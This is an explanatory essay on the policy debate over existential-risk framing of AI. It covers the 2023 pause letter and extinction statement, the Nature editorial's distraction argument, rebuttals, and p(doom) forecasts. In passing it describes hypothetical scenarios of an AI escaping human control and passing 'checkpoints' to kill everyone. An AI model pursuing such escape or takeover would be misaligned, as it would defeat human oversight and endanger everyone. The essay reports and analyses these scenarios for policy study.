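# Does existential-risk framing help or hinder AI safety policy?

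## What the dispute is about and how it began

Existential-risk framing presents AI policy mainly as a way to prevent human extinction or the loss of human control over AI. In spring 2023, several hundred researchers and executives signed a public warning that AI could drive humanity extinct, and people who work on AI policy have disagreed about the effects of such warnings since then. Some say the warnings draw attention, money and lawmaking away from the harms AI already causes. Others say that serious work on large-scale risk needs the attention the warnings bring, and that AI regulation in general may benefit from it. The best-known version of the criticism is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, and a new round of warnings in 2026 revived the dispute.

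The dispute is about whether talking about extinction leads to better AI laws. Knowing exactly how dangerous advanced AI is would not by itself settle it.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual AI example is a system more capable than people that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and that nobody can switch off. In this debate the term mostly means extinction, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that researchers who study bias and discrimination also speak of risks that are existential for a particular person or community. Some of the misunderstanding in the debate comes from these two meanings.

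A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that need not threaten humanity's survival. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen that killed several million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive. The distinction matters for policy because a lawmaker can vote to test whether AI models help people make bioweapons on the basis of catastrophic risk alone, without having any opinion about extinction.

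Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, including biased decisions, misinformation, fraud, surveillance and exploited labour. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) gives the example of workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of generative systems.

A framing is a choice of which concern to emphasize. A legislator could defend a rule requiring developers to test models before release as protection against extinction, engineered pandemics or biased hiring software. That choice might affect who supports the rule and how officials enforce it, even if the text stays the same.

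### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in its first report, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page for *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) now shows 31,810 signatures. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

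The pause letter raises concerns besides extinction, though people remember it as an extinction warning. It gives its reasons as four questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The first two are not about existential risk. The policy requests are broader still, and include a dedicated regulator, outside audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real.

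Researchers who study AI's present harms still attacked the letter within days. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the hazards of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell responded, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The four researchers endorsed the watermarking proposal in a reply published by DAIR on 31 March, but objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they listed as worker exploitation, mass data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. That objection was too broad. The letter addressed synthetic media when it discussed propaganda and watermarking, and it addressed the concentration of power when it refused to leave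 such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a line the critics themselves quoted with approval. But they were right that it said nothing about labour or data theft.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to early signatories of the pause letter and heard back from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The study was coursework at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was not peer reviewed, and the 37 people who chose to reply are not a representative sample of the more than 30,000 signatories. Their answers still make it unsafe to assume that everyone who signed expected extinction.

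On 29 March Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned for some twenty years that AI more intelligent than people would kill everyone, argued in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The pause letter had only touched on extinction, but Yudkowsky based his whole case and his policy demands on it. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

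Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. He wrote that he left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he was worried about convincing fake text and images, lost jobs, and systems more intelligent than people, which he had until recently thought were 30 to 50 years away or more. He was again warning about several kinds of risk, and news coverage again focused on the last.

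The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It frames AI purely as an existential risk, listing no other harms and proposing no policy. The center explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help.

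More than 350 people had signed the statement on the day of its release, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Much of the statement's news value came from the company heads' signatures, which also gave rise to critics' most lasting suspicion, that the warning served the people issuing it.

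In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and wanted governments to address them while also confronting the threat to human existence. Most people saw only the one-sentence statement and would not have learned this from it.

### Two research communities

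The two sides in these exchanges came mostly from different fields. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers study whom systems in use harm and who should be held accountable, and they tend to trace the harm to institutions and to the history reflected in the data. AI safety began with writers such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried about machines more intelligent than people, and it became a technical programme for making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, and on longtermism, loosely the view that people in the far future matter morally as much as people alive today.

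Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between the two fields. From about 102,000 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that dealt with either subject and sorted them by keywords. In the resulting co-author network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as "mixed". The keyword method inflates that share, because one term from the other field's list is enough to make an author mixed. Even allowing for that, many regular contributors do not fit neatly under either label. The study also covers only who writes papers with whom, not who influences legislation.

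Bristow and colleagues argue that the names for the two sides are misleading. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people policed. Calling one side "ethics" suggests that the other has none, although longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Near-term" is the wrong word for bias, which will last a long time, and "long-term" may be wrong for loss of control, which could do serious damage within a decade. They find that the two groups support many of the same policies and both believe that technology companies do not take responsibility seriously. On this account, the groups disagree most about how likely it is that an AI system will escape control.

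People often share the concerns of both camps. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, which would suggest he belongs to the safety camp. When Struckman and Kupiec interviewed him, he raised the difficulty of specifying a system's goals, but he also talked about propagandists and about chatbots that, unlike respectable journalists, have no practice of retracting their errors.

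### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about existential-risk framing usually mix up how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is, whether talking about it displaces other concerns, and whether talking about it leads to good policy. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

A person can accept that the risk exists and still reject the framing, as Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan did in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the same day as the extinction statement. They granted that the year's advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future AI would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority. They argued that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help will probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also argued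 that the rules industry leaders had proposed against rogue systems would strengthen those same leaders.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, took nearly the opposite position. He told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line" of the pause letter. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, and he declined to say whether it was coming. He worried about polarisation and phishing. He signed the letter anyway because he saw it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

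People's estimates of the chance of extinction affect how much neglect of other AI harms they will tolerate. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may accept some neglect of hiring bias so that extinction risk gets attention, while someone who puts it at zero will accept none. But researchers can investigate how much neglect actually occurs without settling how likely extinction is.

Whether extinction warnings displace other causes is also a separate question from whether they lead to good policy. The warnings might take nothing from other causes and still lead to a bad law, such as a licensing scheme that only the largest companies can afford. That would be regulatory capture, where regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Or the warnings might crowd out some work on bias but lead to required audits that later catch biased systems as well.

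### What would count as help or hindrance

Interest in nearly every AI topic rose after ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison reveals little about the effect of extinction warnings. If concern about bias grew in 2023, it might have grown faster or more slowly without them. Useful evidence compares people who saw the warnings with similar people who did not, or traces funding and legal texts closely enough to show what the warnings' advocates added or pushed out. There are five possible sources of such evidence.

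- Concern. If the warnings distract, people who read them should report less worry about present harms than people who did not. Concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked, differs from salience, which is how highly they rank the issue among all others. A warning could leave the first untouched and still shift the second.
- Support for rules. The framing helps if it makes people readier to back regulation than other wordings do, and hinders if it strikes them as far-fetched or leaves them feeling that nothing can be done.
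- Money. Funders of work on present harms might cut their grants, or new donors might arrive for AI as a whole. A growing budget for extinction research shows displacement only if it came at the expense of something else.
- Laws passed. The texts show whether legislators who acted after the warnings covered only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or dealt with discrimination, fraud and labour too. Bills that failed count as well, if the framing helped to sink them.
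- Who is consulted. DAIR wanted a say for immigrants subjected to digital border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. If governments that took up extinction risk then invited mainly company heads and safety researchers, the framing narrowed the conversation, even if the resulting rules looked broad on paper.

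## The Nature editorial and the case for concentrating on present harms

About four weeks after the extinction statement, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics of the pause letter had expressed the same view since March. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who attacks the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), points out that the editors had spoken to some of the academics who held this view. The editorial gave it the backing of a prestigious journal. Price writes that *Nature* has a bigger pulpit in science policy than even the most distinguished individual scientist.

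### What the editors claimed

The editorial contains several claims about cause and effect, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarize the editorial's argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The editors thought that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which makes a catastrophic war more likely by speeding up the development of AI-powered weapons. So they too feared a large-scale disaster, one that warnings about existential risk would help cause.

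The editors also thought that talk of existential risk benefits companies. In a passage Price quotes, they wrote that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The point about investment is plausible, since investors would want a share in such a machine. The point about regulation is less clear, because a warning that a product may kill everyone sounds like a reason to regulate it. The editors may have meant that a government will hesitate to slow down its own firms if it believes the winner of the race gets everything. Whatever they meant, evidence that such warnings led to stricter rules would count against their claim.

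They also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of technology executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation, and leaves out other perspectives. Such a group can in effect decide who counts as an expert, and it is unlikely to include someone who was refused a loan by a biased algorithm.

The editors ended by asking for "serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them". Their complaint about exclusion also implies a need to consult people outside the industry, including those whom AI has already harmed.

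The editors also questioned motives, comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. The editorial's other arguments don't depend on this accusation, since a sincere warning could still start an arms race or crowd out other voices. In a reply that first circulated as *Nature and the machines*, Price argues that the editors ignored how serious the consequences of being wrong would be.

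### The harms the critics had in mind

Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar case in May 2023, just after Hinton left Google. *No need to wait for the future* listed bias, misinformation and environmental damage. A recruitment program might favour men for a computing job because it has learned that most computer experts are men. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, had to ban ChatGPT's answers because they read as if a person had written them but were wrong more often than not. A medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

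Nature's editors stated that imagined catastrophes divert attention from present harms, but did not explain how. Much of their case depends on their denial that AI was on a path towards machines that could surpass human intelligence. That was a judgement about the AI of spring 2023, and readers who do not share it will want to know how much attention the warnings divert.

That August, Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in *Scientific American*. It has the longest list of harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers commit wage theft. Like DAIR's reply to the pause letter, the article gives a good deal of space to labour. Gig workers and contractors label disturbing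 material so that chatbots will not repeat it, and employers lay people off and rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output.

Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, took the argument to the Senate in a written statement, saying that existential risks should not distract legislators from the harms Americans suffer today. She argued that politicians of the last century were right to act against nuclear war because they had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people and societies, but that no comparable evidence about AI justifies lawmakers' "undivided attention". Few people ask for undivided attention, though, and Haven granted that a doomsday is a possible risk. Her point about evidence also concerns how likely the catastrophe is, which is a separate question from whether discussing it distracts legislators from present harms.

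These harms are real, but listing them does not show that anyone neglects them because of extinction warnings. It was already hard to draw political attention to wage theft and biased hiring long before AI was in the news. The critics needed to explain how the warnings make the neglect worse, and they gave two quite different explanations.

### Limited attention

One argument is that attention, money and legislative time are scarce, so devoting more of them to extinction risk leaves less for other problems. Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition, made this argument in an extract that AIPressRoom reposted as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. She wrote that calling hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She objects to a ranking that plays down existing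 harms, and someone can warn about extinction without ranking harms that way. She added that she does not oppose preventing fatal AI systems, and recommended a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long advocated.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all of whom work on AI, tried to explain the mechanism. They were responding to the extinction statement, particularly its demand that extinction risk be a "global priority".

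The *Noema* essay starts from the limits on institutions. A government passes only so many laws in a year, researchers can think about only so many problems, and funders pay for what society has identified as a priority. Making extinction one of society's highest priorities therefore takes attention and resources from something else. Many signatories of the statement wanted to make all AI risks a priority together. The essay replies that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so public discussion tends to collect around one subject, which will probably be a threat as dramatic as extinction.

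They also argue that rules written for superintelligence may fit other problems badly. Limiting the open release of AI models makes sense if the fear is an uncontrollable autonomous system, but it could hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about existential risk could leave them less time to ask whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

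The authors conclude that prioritising existential risk may weaken work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". They reason that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone only after passing a series of checkpoints, such as gaining control of weapons of mass destruction or of a fully automated economy. People who work on surveillance, manipulation and the military misuse of AI would be guarding some of those checkpoints anyway.

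This is the most careful version of the case. It concedes that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, that some research on existential risk should continue, and that most people raising the alarm are sincere. Its account of how existential-risk framing hinders safety policy is still weak in parts.

Limited attention can be divided in new ways. The authors themselves worry that extinction will crowd out climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. If legislators who used to spend their time on migration now spend it on AI, society may be worse off, but the people working on biased algorithms might get a larger audience than before. The distraction hypothesis requires AI's present harms in particular to lose attention, and scarcity alone does not show that they will.

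The asymmetry is also hard to reconcile with the premise that political attention is limited. If a parliament has time for only one AI bill, a bill about hiring software displaces a bill about extinction as much as the reverse. The editorial avoids this problem only by assuming that work on present harms also protects well against extinction. Someone who thinks a dangerous system could arise inside a laboratory before anyone has misused it will not accept that assumption.

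Their comparison with asteroids also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Society spends little on deflecting asteroids, they write, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. That justifies spending little on preventing extinction from AI only if such extinction is improbable too. Their argument about ill-fitting rules holds even if the danger is real, because a legislature with unlimited time could still pass a law that happened to damage transparency.

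In 2024, the medical ethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues suggested a more psychological mechanism in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. They wrote that the danger of catastrophizing is that it "sells too well". Misinformation and loss of privacy look trivial beside human annihilation, and people may wonder why they should care about algorithmic bias at all. On this account, people would lose interest in these harms even if they had attention to spare. Experiments that measure concern can test this directly.

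The ethicists' full article, *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), makes a milder recommendation than *Nature*'s headline. They propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes seriously extinction from AI, extinction from other causes, the harms AI does now, and its potential benefits. They argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI because it might destroy humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they think are at least as likely to do so.

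### The charge that the framing serves companies

The other account is that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, because it advertises their products as immensely powerful and shifts scrutiny from what they sell today to what they might build later.

Commentators often present the two accounts together, but either could be true without the other. Attention could drift away from present harms even if everyone who warned of extinction were sincere and had no money at stake. Regulatory capture could also benefit companies without anyone losing interest in present harms. The account based on interests requires separate evidence about lobbying and about how companies respond to proposed legislation that would bind them.

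Timnit Gebru made the second charge at a conference in June 2023. In Swoboda and colleagues' summary of the reporting, she saw the extinction narrative as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies and questioned why they had gone from praising AI to warning about it. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2024 blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that companies use existential risk to present themselves as careful, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with harms they already cause. He added that politicians benefit too, because focusing on existential risk distracts from their failure to deal with present problems.

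Hanna and Bender argued that corporate AI research misdirects regulators. They wrote that corporate laboratories publish papers outsiders cannot check, such as a 155-page Microsoft preprint that claims to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's own reports on the model, which did not describe its training data. In their account, people worried about extinction then cite this "junk science", which directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The complaint about secrecy is sound, because without a description of the training data, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 solves problems it has not seen before. The claim about regulators is weaker. As evidence, the article mentions the voluntary commitments that AI companies made after meeting President Biden in summer 2023. Those show companies avoiding binding rules, which they might have managed just as well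 if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Jecker's group described the problem less accusingly, as a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest such as profit tends to bias someone's judgement about what should come first. This can happen without dishonesty. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker said that technology leaders should not lead public debates about ethics, because they have no training in the subject and a stake in the result. She added that most people in the industry don't need to worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will turn them down for a job. The group's article also cites a Stanford report which found that authors with industry ties produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. The figure covers AI ethics as a whole, so it is evidence of industry's weight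 in the field but has little to do with extinction.

Companies might also benefit from a change in what "safe" means. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes a person whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with race, although the software has no bug and nobody has hacked it. If the system gives no reasons, the applicant may never find out what happened, and the developer can go on calling the system safe. He worries that governments which adopt "AI safety" as their goal will give such systems "a veneer" of respectability. As evidence that this was already happening, he compares the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, where "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, with a sentence in a December 2023 European Parliament press release about ensuring that AI is safe. This evidence is thin, because a press release is a poor guide to what a law requires.

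Buolamwini wrote that companies that say they fear existential risk could show they are sincere by not releasing the tools they claim could end humanity.

The argument from interests also applies to people who play down extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called for full attention to AI's current problems and dismissed much of the rest as speculative and futuristic. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google. Both companies sell AI and would prefer to avoid strict regulation. If a financial interest is a reason to distrust Sam Altman's warning, it is also a reason to distrust Clegg's reassurance, and readers have to judge both on the evidence.

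### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues complained that critics had made the case almost entirely in the media, without anyone stating its premises explicitly. They set out the premises themselves, drawing on the *Nature* editorial, Thorstad's post and the reporting on Gebru, and called it the Distraction Argument. It runs as follows.

1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects:
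   - hype about AI and investment in it increase;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, and argue for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in future.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI.

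The conclusion is that talk of existential risk does distract from present harms. This follows logically from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. For each effect, the authors ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has an interest in the argument failing. Readers can check the paper's logic themselves, so the affiliation matters more for the examples, which the authors were free to choose.

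Their strongest argument is about investment. Funding for generative AI did increase, nearly octupling from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they offer a simpler explanation than extinction warnings: ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed researchers at the same time, which could have led to both the investment and the warnings. The warnings may still have had some effect of their own, but nobody can infer one from the two rising together. Extra investment, they add, could also pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

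On the dominance of executives, they point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. This misses the critics' complaint, which was about who was absent, since all the signatories were taking part in the framing. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, so the pattern existed at least there. Their point about what caused this dominance is much stronger. They observe that executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. Technology companies would probably have dominated the hearings whatever the subject.

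Their reply on how companies frame the discussion depends mostly on two stories. Google's chief executive called biased outputs from the Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. Neither story shows much, because a company has to respond when its product embarrasses it, and can do so while its lobbyists talk about the distant future. It can also restrict what its staff tell regulators while its chief executive warns the public about extinction. The authors sensibly point out that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people may demand more of it.

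The political examples come from the United States, where California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These examples disprove the strong claim that politicians had stopped caring about present harms. They are weaker against the argument from scarcity, because a vetoed bill still takes up months of legislators' time, and a count of signed laws leaves out any that legislators never got round to writing.

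The authors discuss scarcity under the second premise, that the four effects would amount to distraction. They answer that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", and that discussion of a very large risk can lead people to consider many smaller ones. They admit that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might require developers to clean their training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider useless. They rely on Grunewald (2023) both for the claim that concern about extinction raises attention to other risks and for the claim that interest in AI ethics and its funding held up. His figures are before-and-after comparisons, so they show little about what effect the warnings had.

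They also defend the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk, by comparing it to climate summits that put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. Everyone at a climate summit agrees that warming is the central problem, but the comparison assumes that extinction is the central problem of AI, which the critics deny.

The reconstruction itself has a larger problem. Its four effects mostly concern companies and politicians, so it captures the argument from interests better than the argument from limited attention. The authors discuss the *Noema* essay's checkpoints at length elsewhere in the paper, but they never examine its account of how public attention gathers around one subject. They also leave out *Nature*'s argument about a race between nations and the ethicists' worry about contrast. Their conclusion that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported"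 is right about the evidence critics had offered by then, but it does not show that distraction doesn't happen.

### Later versions of the argument

Some critics have since made a more modest claim. The European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch said in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously, but objected to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets while capable models already in use need governing. A companion page, *AGI and longtermist abstractions*, makes the same complaint about money and attributes longtermism's resources partly to how well it suits Silicon Valley's ambitions. A government could satisfy these critics while addressing extinction risk, provided it gave that risk proportionate attention.

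The manuscript *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes this argument further, treating the existential-risk narrative as an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism and an AI investment bubble. It also proposes a mechanism, "public paralysis", in which people come to accept present harms as something they must endure to avert an apocalypse. That would be worse than inattention, since people would know about the harms and put up with them.

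By September 2026, the scholarly debate had shifted from how existential-risk framing affects individuals to how it affects institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which existential-risk stories did not reduce people's concern about current harms. The review treats this as evidence against the idea that such stories distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect governments' agendas, research funding and the choice of experts. *Nature*'s complaint about a narrow group is one of these open questions.

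*Nature* has changed its emphasis. Its one-page piece from January 2026, *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety*, opens by noting that countries passed at least 30 AI laws in 2023 and another 40 in 2024. *Nature*'s *China is leading the world on AI governance* lists inequality, crime and misinformation among AI's possible harms, then mentions that some researchers warn of existential risk, a subject the journal had once told people to stop talking about. The change is small, because neither piece makes extinction the main reason to regulate, and "safety" is a broad enough word to cover biased hiring.

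In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace of development. *Let AI safety catch up*, an editorial in *The Indian Express*, said the warning must not be dismissed. The newspaper suspected, much as *Nature*'s editors would have in 2023, that the companies might use the pause to avoid growing hostility over AI's environmental and economic effects. But it considered their motives irrelevant and wanted governments to use the time to set safety standards, for instance by making mandatory the access that two companies had offered to independent evaluators.

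## The case for public attention to catastrophic risk

Defenders of the extinction warnings usually argue that a large enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and that this attention also helps with the harms AI does now. Huw Price made both arguments in his reply to *Nature*'s editorial, though he worked out only the first in detail. He drafted the reply in July 2023 with Matthew Connelly, a historian who then directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price was once the centre's academic director, so both men had a professional stake in the subject. Price alone wrote a longer version, which *Royal Society Open Science* published in May 2024.

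### An unequal burden of proof

Price's principle is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He shortened this to "big bang, low bar" to give scientists and journalists a slogan as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation".

To get from there to a burden of proof, he relies on the philosopher Heather Douglas. Anyone who judges an uncertain claim can accept it when it is false or reject it when it is true, and how hard they should try to avoid each mistake depends on how much harm it would do. An emergency room tests many healthy people with chest pain because an unnecessary test is much better than sending home someone having a heart attack. A criminal court would rather acquit some guilty people than convict an innocent one, so the prosecution has to prove its case. Douglas concluded that scientists have the same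 responsibility as everyone else to consider the consequences of their errors.

Price applies this to AI. Wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction could lead to everyone's death, while taking an imaginary risk seriously would only waste some effort. People who want to set the risk aside therefore have to prove much more than people who want to discuss it. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have met that standard, and he asks whether even the expert critics have allowed for being wrong. Someone who is 99.9% sure that AI will not cause extinction still leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will.

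This argument works well against an editorial that told people to stop talking, since talking does little harm. It gives much weaker support to any particular law, and Price says little about the harm of acting on a false alarm. Banning the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would do a great deal of harm if the alarm were false, so by Douglas's reasoning the ban's supporters would need more evidence.

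### The Challenger example

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in its booster rockets, had failed after a cold night. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned his managers six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but gave way when NASA officials objected.

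Price draws some rules from this for unprecedented risks. Decision-makers should listen to the experts, expect them to say unwelcome things, and remember that people whose interests are threatened by a warning may attack the experts' motives. He admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has yet built the kind of AI that could end humanity. NASA also had procedures for hearing such a warning, even if they failed. Price thinks that because AI lacks similar institutions, influential journals have to take more responsibility.

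Another difference, which he does not mention, is that Boisjoly wanted to stop a launch his own employer stood to gain from, while the company heads who signed the extinction statement kept building the technology. This makes their motives harder to judge than Boisjoly's.

### One in a hundred trillion

NASA's managers told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they put the risk closer to 1 in 100.

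At the managers' target, the expected number of deaths per launch was 7 × 1/100,000, or 0.00007. With eight billion people at risk, an extinction probability of 0.00007 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about 1 in 114 trillion, gives the same expected number of deaths. If every death counts equally, a society that held the shuttle to NASA's target should therefore worry about any extinction risk above that probability. Even at the engineers' much worse odds, the matching figure is about 1 in 100 billion.

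Price bases his standard on commercial aviation rather than on this calculation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, and he suggests that one accident per 10 million flights is "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI. At 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths would be 800, over eleven million times the expected loss at NASA's target. Price's limit is low, but matching NASA's expected loss would require a far lower one.

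The sum shows why the principle is powerful, but applying it literally is a mistake because nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 100 trillion from a risk of zero. No physicist could prove that a new particle accelerator is that safe, so anyone could hold up any project by describing how it might end the world. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. When one of the NASA officials asked Thiokol, "When do you want me to launch, next April?", he was making a cruder version of the same objection.

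Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His only source for this is a 2021 survey whose results appeared on a forum for effective altruists, who worry about this risk more than most people do. His answer therefore depends a good deal on whether such estimates mean anything.

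### Whether p(doom) can guide policy

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should not act on these numbers. They wrote that a government owes people a reason when it limits their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

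One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it prices a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but there is no such theory of technological progress. That leaves personal judgement, or what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

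In late 2022, before GPT-4 was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that covered the risk of human extinction from AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of that group gave figures close to zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

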